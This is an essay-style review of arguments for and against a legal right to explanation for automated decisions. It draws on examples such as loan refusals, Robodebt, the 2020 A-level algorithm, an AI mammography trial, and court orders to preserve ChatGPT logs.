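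A sceptic might say that people only need evidence that something went wrong. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Each application included a personality test, and every employer rejected him, though he was qualified for all the jobs. He had bipolar disorder, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. His father filed a discrimination complaint based on this information, without any explanation from the employers.

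Vredenburgh replies that Behm's father was a retired lawyer, and that most people wouldn't have recognised the score as grounds for a complaint. An applicant who learns that she was rejected for a job because of her credit score probably won't know that the employer treated it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. To contest the decision, she needs what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation, which states the rule and the main reasons for thinking it appropriate. This is close to what earlier sections called a justification.

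Vredenburgh thinks people can often contest a decision without a detailed account of their own case. Her example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent out welfare debt notices automatically. It spread each person's yearly income evenly across the fortnights of the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earned A$26,000 in six months, then earned nothing for six months while she claimed benefits. The scheme would treat her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, so she would appear to have claimed benefits while earning. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could see the mistake and correct it.

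Describing the rule helps in this example because the fault was in the rule. If the rule is fine but the data are wrong, as when the faulty import dropped a digit from the loan applicant's income, a description of the rule won't help her. She needs to see the figures recorded for her.

### Planning

A refused applicant also wants to know what to do next. The counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed seem suited to this, but Vredenburgh prefers a broader explanation. She wants decision-makers to state the rule and what generally causes the result it is meant to reward. A lender would explain what tends to make borrowers repay, rather than which different inputs would have changed its model's decision.

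One reason to explain decisions to the people they affect is to discourage gaming. If a university ranking counts recreational facilities as a sign of student welfare, universities can climb it by building gyms, whether or not students are better off. Explaining what improves student welfare would direct universities' efforts toward that instead.

Because the model makes the decision, an applicant could follow sound advice about managing money and still be refused if the model counts something that has little to do with repayment. Vredenburgh includes the rule in her explanation for roughly this reason, since a lender may reward one route to creditworthiness more than another. A counterfactual still seems better for someone who wants to reapply next month, and Vredenburgh's explanation seems better for someone deciding how to run her finances over several years.

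In *Beyond Transparency*, Zeynep Pamuk raises a different worry, that counterfactuals give people instructions without reasons, so people have to take them on authority. She imagines a child-protection algorithm that lists what parents would have to do to keep their child, which might be to get mental health treatment, give up alcohol or move house. The parents would learn how to keep their child, but the state would gain a great deal of power over how they live, and they couldn't argue with the algorithm as they could with a human caseworker.

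### Respect

A third view is that people deserve reasons even when they can't act on them. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, quote the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who wrote that unreasoned coercion "denies our moral agency and our political standing". Supreme courts publish reasons for their rulings although nobody can appeal, and the losing side can still criticise those rulings in public.

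To show respect, an explanation would have to be true, and someone at the institution would have to take responsibility for it. A chart of SHAP values with no commentary would hardly be enough. The argument from respect is the hardest to weigh against costs, because it involves no benefit that a regulator could measure.

### Public power

The last argument comes from John Rawls's idea of public reason. Roughly, political power is legitimate only if those who hold it can justify it with reasons that citizens of different beliefs could accept. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure concludes that organisations should have a legal duty to show they can explain and justify their automated decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights and opportunities. Binns (2018), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, adds that a decision-maker is accountable to people only if it owes them a justification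 and may face consequences when they find it inadequate.

Maclure thinks critics' common reply that human minds are black boxes too compares the wrong things, because human decision-makers reason within institutions, where other people can question them and demand justifications. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that people who state their reasons often hold themselves to those reasons afterwards, which a program that generates explanations does not do.

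It is less clear that public reason requires an explanation of each output. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that citizens are entitled to reasons why the state permits a medical AI system. A health ministry could give such reasons for an opaque diagnostic tool by pointing to rigorous tests of its performance. *No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) also rejects the public-reason version of the right, along with most others. The objection seems correct for individual outputs, but it leaves in place a duty to justify the system. Maclure accepts that institutions can meet the demand for reasons without making the software itself interpretable.

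### What the right would cost

Explanations simple enough to follow may leave out what matters, while detailed ones tailored to each person may cost too much. Vredenburgh therefore asks only for a high-level description of the rules, along with free experts to help people use it. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants received notices citing "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which document or signature was missing. An expert who sees many such notices can also spot patterns that no single claimant could.

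She thinks the duty should depend on the stakes. If a high-stakes process distributes harms or entitlements, the right rules out opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to comply. If it distributes benefits, such as jobs, more abstract explanations are enough, and the expert could be an AI system. She also concedes that explaining why a benefit was refused can't overturn the refusal unless there is an appeals process.

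### What reasons do in law

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues test the case by asking whether explaining AI outputs to the people affected could achieve what giving reasons achieves in law. They identify four functions of giving reasons: improving the decision, supporting due process, acknowledging human agency, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. They think explanations of AI outputs serve the first three functions badly but are worryingly effective at strengthening the decision-maker's authority.

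Having to write reasons improves human decisions because it changes how people decide. A judge who must give reasons slows down, avoids rulings she could not defend, and worries about what colleagues will think. A model does none of this, and calculating SHAP values afterwards does not change its output. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that a duty to explain might influence the people who design and deploy the model, but they expect the effect to be small.

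The duty to explain a lending decision falls on the lender, whose staff choose the model and decide how much weight to give it. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that the final decision is what must be explainable. A loan officer could look harder at an application because of an opaque score, then refuse it on grounds she can state without mentioning the score. There is some evidence that legal duties affect what firms do. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, cites research in which legislation was one of the main reasons financial institutions adopted internal rules on explainability. The same research found that banks used interpretable models mainly to help their own developers, so it doesn't show that customers got better decisions.

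In discussing due process, Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that methods such as LIME and SHAP produce clues for an expert to follow up. They say most laypeople could not read the charts, and that if an expert translates them, people end up trusting the expert rather than the explanation. This is a good objection to sending people charts, but a lender can give its reasons in words instead. The Australian averaging rule, for example, fits in a sentence. Even when people have to trust an expert, the expert needs the reasons. Defendants can't check their lawyers' expertise, but the lawyers still need to know the case against their client.

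They have a stronger point about incentives. The applicant wants an explanation that helps her change the result, while the lender wants one that helps defend it. In the loan example, two counterfactuals were true and several sets of SHAP shares were defensible, so the lender could choose whichever caused it the least trouble. The applicant can't check that choice from a letter, so someone else outside the firm would have to.

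They also ask whether a machine can acknowledge anybody's agency, but leave the question open. The respect argument doesn't depend on the answer, because the lender, not the machine, owes the applicant respect.

The fourth function worries them most. They cite research in which people were more willing to comply with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification, and findings that language models can write convincing explanations of wrong answers. They also reproduce a 2017 survey of research on explanations, which found that work on persuasion and user trust was growing rapidly while work on transparency was flat or falling. A right to explanation might therefore give institutions an effective way to pacify people.

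The best reply is that institutions can do this already, since without a legal duty a lender could send any soothing letter it liked, or none. A duty to describe the procedure "actually applied", as the Court of Justice put it, at least gives an authority grounds to object to a misleading description. That helps only if the authority checks, and few applicants will know to ask it to. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no alternative. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, agrees that automated systems can hardly supply the kind of explanation that the moral arguments call for, and proposes evaluating the systems by their outcomes instead.

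### Justifying the decision

Górski also thinks technical explanations fail consumers, but he concludes that the law should require more. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, or how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, or the reasoning that supports it. People expect a judge to give the facts, the law and an argument connecting them, not to report which neurons fired. A Polish judge who relies on an expert witness can't simply write that the expert has decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard.

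His legal basis is the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which entitles borrowers to a clear explanation of any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing, including its logic, significance and effects. He reads the directive as displacing Article 86 of the AI Act for consumer credit. He argues that the "explanation" should include a justification that sets out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and a chain of argument. He also draws on guidelines endorsed by the EU's data protection regulators, under which a firm would say what categories of data it used and why they are relevant, how it built the person's profile, and how the profile affected the decision.

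If courts accepted this reading, legislators would not have to change the directive. The lender would have to write a different letter, perhaps like this:

> We recorded your income as £3,000 a year and your credit history as eight months. We consider both because, among our past borrowers, people with low incomes and short histories defaulted more often. Our policy is to refuse loans above a set level of risk, and your application was above it. You can correct these figures, give us your views and ask an employee to review the decision.

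Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that a reliable and justifiable model can deserve trust even if nobody can explain it. They separate motivating reasons, which move somebody to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. An American appeal court reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion without trying to find out whether something else motivated her. They think institutions should review AI decisions the same way.

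One of their own examples shows the risk in this. They imagine a simple, transparent algorithm that allocates donated organs on sensible grounds, except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Their point is that understanding a system doesn't always increase trust in it. But people could object to the sports car rule only because they could see what the algorithm computed. A hospital that owed patients only a justification could cite the sensible grounds and never mention the car. So a duty to justify decisions needs to come with a duty to report faithfully how they were made. Otherwise, the lender's letter could be persuasive but have nothing to do with its model.

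### Justifying the system

Pamuk would move the justification from the single decision to the system as a whole. She lists five things that a government could justify:

1. why one person got the decision they did;
2. the rule or algorithm itself;
3. the choice of what the system should optimise;
4. how, and how well, developers trained it to do that;
5. its effects on different groups and on relations between them.

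Counterfactuals and disclosures about the model address the first two. Pamuk wants officials to concentrate on the other three and to defend their choices publicly by appealing to political values such as fairness. *Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) had earlier proposed explaining an algorithm by its goals and by evidence of how far it achieves them. Pamuk adds political accountability, in which the public can reject the goals and punish the officials responsible.

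Pamuk's clearest case is the algorithm that graded British school leavers in 2020, after the government cancelled A-level exams because of the pandemic. It combined each school's past results with teachers' rankings of their pupils. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools had the biggest reductions. A counterfactual explanation might have been that such a student needed to rank higher in her class, which would have put the burden on the people the system treated worst. The government instead said it wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the distribution of grades close to that of past years, which let the public connect those aims to the pattern of losses. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the top civil servant at the education department both left their posts. Pamuk says the algorithm broke no law, so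 a legal challenge would not have addressed what people objected to.

She credits the government's explanations with triggering the outrage, but students could already compare their results with the grades they had expected. The algorithm was also a fairly simple formula that did not use machine learning. Officials might find it much harder to connect their aims to the results of an opaque model.

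The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a machine-learning system used in Pennsylvania, gives each child referred to the county's child-welfare service a risk score. Call screeners use the score alongside their own judgement to decide whether to investigate. The county published its methods and much of its data, and commissioned outside evaluations and an ethics study. The designers reported that the tool reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant bias, but other researchers found racial disparities in its predictions that screeners had reduced by distrusting the scores. Pamuk argues that this openness mainly served experts, and that county officials never publicly defended their goals and trade-offs to the families most affected. That seems a fair criticism, although settling whether the predictions were biased would require better evidence rather than a public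 hearing.

"Catch and Revoke" is a US State Department policy, announced in March 2025, that uses an AI tool to search foreign students' social media posts for support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. According to news reports, the department revoked 1,400 visas in the policy's first month and a half. It did not show students the evidence against them or explain how it used the tool. Telling a student which phrases to delete would have taught others to censor themselves. A list of the phrases the tool weighted heavily would have raised suspicions of bias without showing whether the tool was biased. Pamuk wants the department to disclose how it defined terms such as "pro-Hamas", what examples it trained the system on, how the effects differ by nationality, and how many mistaken revocations it would accept to avoid missing a real sympathiser. But a student whose post the tool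 had misread would also need to know which post it was.

Pamuk's proposal would create a new legal duty for public bodies, owed to the public as a whole. Officials would have to publish the system's purpose, trade-offs and effects, then answer for them in legislatures or public hearings that could lead to sanctions. She admits that the proposal depends on an engaged public and on institutions that can penalize officials for bad answers. The duty would not cover private lenders unless legislators extended it.

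The two proposals would expose different faults, so adopting one is a poor reason to drop the other. A-level students could have received accurate letters about their own grades without learning that large state schools had fared worst. A public defence of a lending system would not reveal that one applicant's income was recorded as £3,000 instead of £30,000, but the applicant would notice the error in Górski's kind of letter.

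## The case for testing and accountable people instead of explanations

A lender could send every refused applicant a letter like Górski's and still use a model that is bad at predicting who will repay. Some writers on AI regulation therefore think a regulator should ask whether a system works and who answers for it when it fails, and leave the model's inner workings alone.

### Bryson's six kinds of explanation

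In her 2019 blog post *Six kinds of explanation for AI (one is useless)*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson describes six kinds of explanation, five of which she considers useful. The loan examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of explanation | Example for the loan model | Bryson's view |
|---|---|---|
| What people did to build, release and run the system | records of who chose the training data and approved the model | mandatory for commercial AI |
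| Which inputs change the output | running the model again with a higher income | probably needed wherever AI deals with people who didn't build it |
| A log of inputs and decisions | the stored application and its score | probably needed wherever AI affects decisions about such people |
| A model in a form that people can read | a points table | up to the vendor |
| A simpler model fitted to the opaque one | LIME | up to the vendor |
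| What every weight does | an account of each number in the network | useless |

Bryson puts records of human actions first because the law can hold only humans accountable. These records show whether a firm took proper care, and they help the firm maintain its software. She would have lenders keep their logs for some years, but have robots overwrite theirs regularly because robots pick up personal data.

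Bryson wrote the post after a panel in Tallinn at which a physicist, Steve Hsu, argued that deep explanation is impossible because nobody knows what every weight in a neural network does. She replies that such an account would be no use anyway. She points out that auditors check a bank's accounts without mapping its employees' synapses, and that people set a table without worrying about whether its molecules will let the plates fall through.

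Bryson seems right that single weights are the wrong level of detail, but there may still be something worth finding inside a network. Buijsman points to work published by the AI company Anthropic in 2024, which isolated parts of a network that cause particular behaviour. Changing those parts changes the outputs, although not always as the researchers intended. The research looks at units larger than a single weight, so it is consistent with Bryson's view.

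Her position leaves room for explanations. She wants nearly every system to allow reruns with altered inputs, which is how a lender would find a counterfactual, though she wouldn't force vendors to use readable models. She thinks vendors who are liable for what their systems do can decide for themselves whether readability is worth any loss of performance, and she doubts that there always is a loss. But this only works if people bring claims. Refused applicants often don't know they have one, and a vendor that expects few claims has little reason to pay for readability.

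### Robbins on which decisions need reasons

Many statements of AI ethics include a principle that AI should be explainable. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues against it roughly as follows:

1. An action calls for an explanation when it can do harm. Robbins asks his daughter for one when she hits her brother, but not when she starts to dance.
2. The need for an explanation therefore attaches to the decision, whoever or whatever makes it. Demanding that all AI be explainable is like demanding that all children be.
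3. When a decision does need an explanation, the point is to let a responsible person accept or overrule it, so she has to know which considerations produced it.
4. She can judge those considerations only if she already knows which ones are acceptable.
5. If she already knows that, a programmer can write them into ordinary software, and there is no need for machine learning.

Robbins concludes that institutions should keep opaque models away from decisions that need explaining, such as loan refusals, and use them freely elsewhere. When software flags a card payment as possible fraud, for example, the bank locks the card until the customer confirms the payment, so all that matters is how often the software is right. He also describes a system that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, which detected 93% of cases, against 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster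 on average. A rule requiring explanations for all AI decisions would keep this system out of use.

The first two premises are convincing, and the law already largely reflects them, since the European rights to an explanation depend on how much a decision affects someone. The fifth premise is the weak one. Everybody agrees that a lender may consider income and credit history, but a list of acceptable considerations doesn't include how to weigh them. In the loan example, the model learned those weights from past cases, including the extra 30 points for having both a low income and a short credit history. A reviewer also doesn't need a complete list to object to a model that penalises people for being short, which is one of Robbins's own examples.

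His argument does show that a lender has less need for an opaque model if it knows which factors it may consider. It could use past cases to set the weights in a points table that anyone can read. Setting the weights this way is still machine learning, so the "catch" favours interpretable models over hand-written rules.

### Outputs that somebody can check

In a later article, *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) asks whether anyone can check an output independently. A doctor can check a diagnosis of skin cancer with a biopsy, and a chess player can judge a surprising move by whether it helps to win the game. Nobody can check in this way whether software picked the best candidate for a job, because even if the new employee does well, a rejected candidate might have done better. Robbins also counts generated text as unverifiable, since people can check the facts in it but there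 is no single correct text.

He argues that an explanation has no ethical value if the output can be checked. When a doctor can check a model's skin cancer diagnosis with a biopsy, she already has the control she needs. The explanation may still have scientific value. If the model relies on an unexpected feature of moles, researchers can test whether that feature matters.

When nobody can check a model's output, people need to judge the considerations behind it, but Robbins thinks post-hoc methods can't supply those considerations. The model's patterns may have no equivalent in human terms, and nobody can tell how well an explanation translates them. He compares using these methods to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to its members. He advises avoiding black boxes wherever interpretability is required.

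He overstates how hard it is to check an explanation. If LIME identifies low income as a major factor, the lender can change the income and see how far the score moves. People also don't check every output that they could. A doctor takes a biopsy of a mole that the software classifies as cancerous, but probably not of one that it classifies as harmless, and a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, lenders find out whether the people they accept repay, but not whether the people they refuse would have.

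### Drugs and mammograms

Doctors have long used paracetamol, aspirin and lithium without understanding precisely how they work, as Michael Da Silva notes in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*. He draws on the philosopher Alex John London, who argued in 2019 that doctors shouldn't put explainability ahead of accuracy where medicine lacks a good causal understanding of a disease. Patients would suffer missed diagnoses and needless tests if they did.

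Da Silva wants medical AI to go through the same institutions as other medical products. Developers would have to meet performance benchmarks at each stage of a clinical trial, ethics boards would oversee the research, and regulators would review safety and efficacy before sale. He acknowledges that critics find the regulators' standards of evidence too low, and he would raise them.

Some defenders of opaque systems require more than good test results. According to Buijsman, Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma count a system as reliable only if its design, upkeep and scientific basis are also sound. Software that rates people's criminality from their faces would not meet this standard even if it scored well in a technical test, because experts have no reason to think faces indicate criminality.

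A Swedish trial is an example of good evidence. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported its final results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice.

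In the other group, the radiologists used Transpara. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes it as a convolutional neural network, a common type of opaque model for images. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

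| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women screened | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got the all-clear) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show that the AI group did no worse on this measure, and it succeeded. This measure includes women whose scans had looked clear, so it provides follow-up that a biopsy of suspicious cases can't. The trial obtained this evidence without anyone having to explain individual risk scores.

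The comparison with drugs has limits, though, because AI systems, unlike paracetamol tablets, receive updates. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. In Sweden the top score determined who got a second radiologist, so an update could change the procedure that the trial tested, perhaps for the better. Regulators would have to decide which updates need new evidence.

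Cancer screening is also unusually well suited to trials, because doctors broadly agree on what counts as a correct answer and can eventually find out what it was. To run a trial of hiring software, researchers would first have to settle what makes someone a good employee.

### The "bait and switch"

Opponents of explainability requirements also argue that people don't get the explanations they were promised. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, accuse advocates of promising the reasons for a decision but delivering a second model's approximation of them.

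They illustrate this with an imaginary law school that admits students based on their college grades and their score on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. On 150 made-up applicants, a simple linear rule makes nine mistakes and a small neural network makes six. Suppose the school chooses the network and explains its decisions with a straight line that matches the network closely for average applicants. Someone with an LSAT score of 175 would conclude from the line that a grade average of about 3.0 was enough, but the network would require 3.4.

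LIME would fit a new line for her. But different applicants would receive different formulas, and a formula that explained one rejection might imply that another rejected applicant should have got in. Babic and Cohen call such explanations "fool's gold". They compare them to the answer of a court clerk who is asked why a prisoner was refused parole. The clerk notices that everyone who got parole that morning had earned a high school equivalency diploma, and says the prisoner was refused for not having one, without knowing whether the judge cared about it.

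The charge of dishonesty is fair when a school presents a local approximation as its admission rule. But giving applicants different explanations is not dishonest in itself, because in a neural network grades can matter more for one applicant than for another. The charge also has little force against a counterfactual such as "You would have got in with a 3.4" if the school has checked it on the network itself, because the statement is then true.

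Babic and Cohen also want more than accuracy. They want interpretable models to be the default unless there is evidence that an opaque one would be more suitable. In criminal justice and the allocation of donor organs, they would accept a less accurate model to see its reasons. Human judges may not know their own motives, they argue, but an interpretable model's actual reasons are available, so institutions should give those. A lender, for example, should not be free to give any legitimate reason that fits the data. This position is hard to reconcile with their 2026 article with Savulescu, which accepted justifications as enough, but it deals better with that article's red sports car example.

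### Replacing "explainability" with specific objectives

Dekker (2022), in *The Impact of Explainable Machine Learning on Innovation in Healthcare*, thinks the word "explainability" is too vague to be a regulatory requirement, and would replace it with specific objectives. For a diagnostic tool, she expects doctors and patients to want to know:

- how accurate it is;
- which kinds of people were in the training data;
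- whether accuracy changes with a patient's clinical or demographic characteristics;
- when it is appropriate to use the tool, and what its limits are.

For a tool that diagnoses skin conditions, for instance, they would need to know whether the developer trained or tested it on people of colour. Robbins cites a mole classifier that performed worse on dark skin, though it didn't count skin colour against anyone. Separate accuracy figures for each group would have revealed this problem, but an explanation of one diagnosis probably would not.

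This proposal is the most practical of those discussed here, because it is clear when a developer has failed to meet it. A regulator can check whether a firm has reported accuracy by skin tone, but could argue for years about whether its model is "explainable".

Dekker's economic argument is weaker. She says that public disclosure of a model would destroy trade secrets, that algorithms are hard to patent, and that developers would therefore innovate less. She prefers that developers disclose models only to the regulator. But she doesn't estimate the size of the effect. She also says that hospitals will develop many of these tools and generally don't compete with each other. If so, disclosure should harm them less.

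She also treats some explanations as noise, such as one that highlights the patient's shoulder as important in a chest X-ray. A busy doctor may well not want to see that, but the developer should want to, because either the explanation is wrong or the model is using something it shouldn't.

### Whether this decision was right

Even an excellent average is of little help in judging a single case. In the AI group of the Swedish trial, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. Its specificity was 98.5%, so it also raised about 15 false alarms per 1,000, and roughly seven in ten of the women with a suspicious result did not have cancer.

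The programme is still a good one, because a suspicious result leads to further tests that give each woman a definite answer. A loan refusal, by contrast, usually ends the process. Robbins gives the example of a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient. It would be absurd to defend her mistake by saying she is the best surgeon in the world. The objection therefore succeeds against opaque systems that make final decisions, but mostly fails when a better check follows.

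### Conditions that nobody tested

Buijsman mentions Tesla cars that slowed down on the motorway because their software mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light. Developers generally discover such mistakes only through extensive testing, since they don't understand the systems well enough to predict them.

This is a good objection to approving a system once and never checking it again. It is a weaker argument for explaining individual outputs, because an explanation of one drive on a moonless night would not have revealed the moon error. A model that engineers could read might have revealed it, but nobody knows how to build one that recognises traffic lights from raw video as well as a neural network does. The more realistic remedies are to state the conditions in which the developer tested the system, monitor it in use, and test it again when the conditions or the software change.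 Buijsman himself thinks the moon error is easy to diagnose from the outputs, although he expects subtler errors to be harder.

### People who work with the system

Most high-stakes systems advise a person who makes the final decision, so the system's accuracy alone doesn't determine the result. Buijsman describes an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Without help they were right 55.5% of the time. With advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, they scored 53.9%, largely because they kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they disagreed with the system. People can also defer too much. In a study of 181 recruiters, those with an 85% accurate assistant put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one.

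Robbins's emergency call software carries the same risk. He says it can't cause harm, because if it misses a cardiac arrest the operator is no worse off than without it. But he concedes in a footnote that operators may come to treat the lack of an alert as evidence that nothing is wrong.

These findings refute the claim that a more accurate system necessarily produces better decisions. They don't show that explanations are the solution, and Buijsman admits that the usual kinds of explanation have done little to improve people's performance in experiments. A regulator could instead require a test of people using the software. The Swedish trial did this, so its results already include the effects of any excessive trust or distrust among the radiologists. Buijsman accepts that there is no objection based on outcomes to an opaque system that leads to better results in practice despite these problems.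 However, few systems get a trial as good as the Swedish one.

His own solution is to change the system's role. One health insurer's software pays claims that score high enough and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI assistance, so every refusal comes from a person who can give reasons for it. A system for suspected sepsis suggests which tests to run and leaves the diagnosis to doctors, who can explain it from the test results. A lender could copy the insurer by automating only approvals. It would save less than if it automated refusals too, and its loan officers might guess that any application that reached them had scored too low for automatic approval.

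### Contesting a decision

People who test a model normally assume that its input data are correct, so their tests would not catch the faulty import in the loan example. Access to her own data would be enough for the applicant to spot that error.

A loan applicant needs more than test results if she accepts the facts but disputes the reasoning, as Buijsman points out. Suppose her income was low last year because she was on maternity leave, and she thinks the lender shouldn't hold that against her. She can't make this argument unless she knows that last year's income counted, and she can't learn that from an accuracy figure. The lender has to give her its reasons or have someone decide her application afresh and explain the result. Holding vendors liable, as Bryson proposes, doesn't remove the need for this, because somebody has to notice a mistake before anyone can be held liable for it,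 and the applicant often knows things about her own life that the lender doesn't.

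## The case that disclosure can lead to function creep and surveillance

Requiring explanations may cause institutions to hold more information about people, and others may then find new uses for it. For example, a lender can only tell an applicant that last year's income counted against her if it still has the figure it used. If she disputes the refusal months later, its staff will also want her application, her score and the version of the model that produced the score. A divorce lawyer, an insurer or the tax authority might want the same records for their own purposes.

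Function creep occurs when a system takes on a different job so gradually that nobody decides whether it should. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, noted that hundreds of publications use the term every year, but that nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in what a data-processing system is properly for. The AI Now Institute gives the example of a system that controls workers' access to company grounds, which the employer might start using to track attendance as well.

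On this definition, the new use isn't necessarily wrong, but it is contestable, so people ought to debate it. A gradual change makes that debate easy to miss. KIM HfG Karlsruhe's *Function creep* summarises a more pessimistic essay by Arif Kornweitz, who thinks creep is how algorithmic systems normally operate, because developers build them to serve many functions. If he is right, anyone who decides to store data should assume somebody will later want to use it for something else.

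### From explanations to surveillance

No single author seems to make the whole argument that explainability requirements lead to surveillance. It has to be assembled from several people's work, roughly as follows:

1. Explaining an output, or reconstructing how it came about, takes records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, want developers and deployers to retain activity logs and give them to investigators on request.
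2. These records are sensitive. Ezell and colleagues study agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, whose logs can include browser history and the text in which the model reasoned about what to do.
3. Once an institution has the records, police, litigants, insurers, employers or the state can demand them. Court cases about cars and chatbots support this.
4. Some of these people will use the records for purposes that nobody considered when the institution began to keep them, which is Koops's function creep.
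5. Explanations and tools for reading a model's internal states can also reveal personal facts that the user never stated. Researchers in computer security and interpretability have shown this in experiments.

The argument holds only if a duty to explain makes institutions store more data, and often the duty adds little. A lender can calculate a counterfactual when it makes the decision, print it in the letter and keep nothing extra. Regulation B already requires American lenders to keep applications for 25 months after they notify the applicant. Investigating a failure demands more records, and institutions are tempted to keep everything because nobody knows beforehand which ones will matter.

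### Crash recorders

Most new cars contain an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data on speed, braking and seat belts when the car crashes. In 2006 the American road safety regulator standardised what these devices record, to help people investigate crashes and check how well safety equipment works. Prosecutors were already using the data for another purpose, as evidence against drivers. In *Matos v. State* (2005), a Florida appeal court upheld a driver's convictions over a fatal crash. The prosecution had relied on speed data from his car at trial.

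This fits Koops's definition well. The device went on recording the same information, but its data was now used as evidence against the driver. Many people would approve of this new use, since the families of crash victims have an obvious interest in how fast the other car was going.

Legislators eventually limited access to the data from cars' event data recorders. The US Driver Privacy Act of 2015 gives ownership of the data to the car's owner or lessee, and anyone else generally needs consent or a court's authorisation to access it. The EU's 2019 vehicle safety regulation is stricter. It requires recorders in new cars, but lets national authorities have the data only for accident research and analysis, and forbids recorders to store anything that would identify the car or its owner.

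Even without these laws, a crash recorder could not support much surveillance. It continually overwrites its data and saves only the seconds around a crash, so it holds no record of where the driver went last month. Devices that transmit data all the time are more worrying. Wisman, in *Purpose and Function Creep by Design*, argues that internet-connected objects will send out so much data about everyday behaviour that it could be used for state surveillance in Europe.

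### The ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over their use of its articles to build AI systems, and other newspapers joined. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the newspapers wanted ChatGPT's logs because these could show how the system used their work. To get an account of the system's outputs, they were therefore asking for records of other people's conversations.

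In January 2025, the magistrate judge in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* refused to make OpenAI preserve everything and asked instead whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted (Wang, 2025). OpenAI objected that users had asked for deletion and that many privacy laws entitled them to it. By May, the company still had not told the judge whether it would save such chats without an order. On 13 May, she ordered it to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including those that a user or a privacy law required it to delete.

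According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but the order required it to keep them for users on its Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and for most businesses using its API. The order exempted Enterprise and education customers. It also didn't affect businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their prompts or answers.

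OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. Under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations* (2025), OpenAI must still hold the logs it had already saved, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains, most of them apparently news sites, wherever the users are.

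The newspapers repeatedly asked for logs and got them. On 5 January 2026 a district judge upheld orders requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The court rejected OpenAI's offer to search for conversations that involved the newspapers and produce only those. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the judge thought the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing protective order protected users' privacy enough. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In November, the publishers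 were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright questions, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

This is strong evidence that people will demand access to stored records. OpenAI had to keep even deleted chats, including any about an illness, from users who had nothing to do with the copyright dispute. The case is weaker evidence against explainability requirements, because no such requirement had made OpenAI keep the logs. The newspapers wanted to find copied articles, not to watch anyone, but the logs also contained users' private conversations.

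### What an explanation reveals about the person

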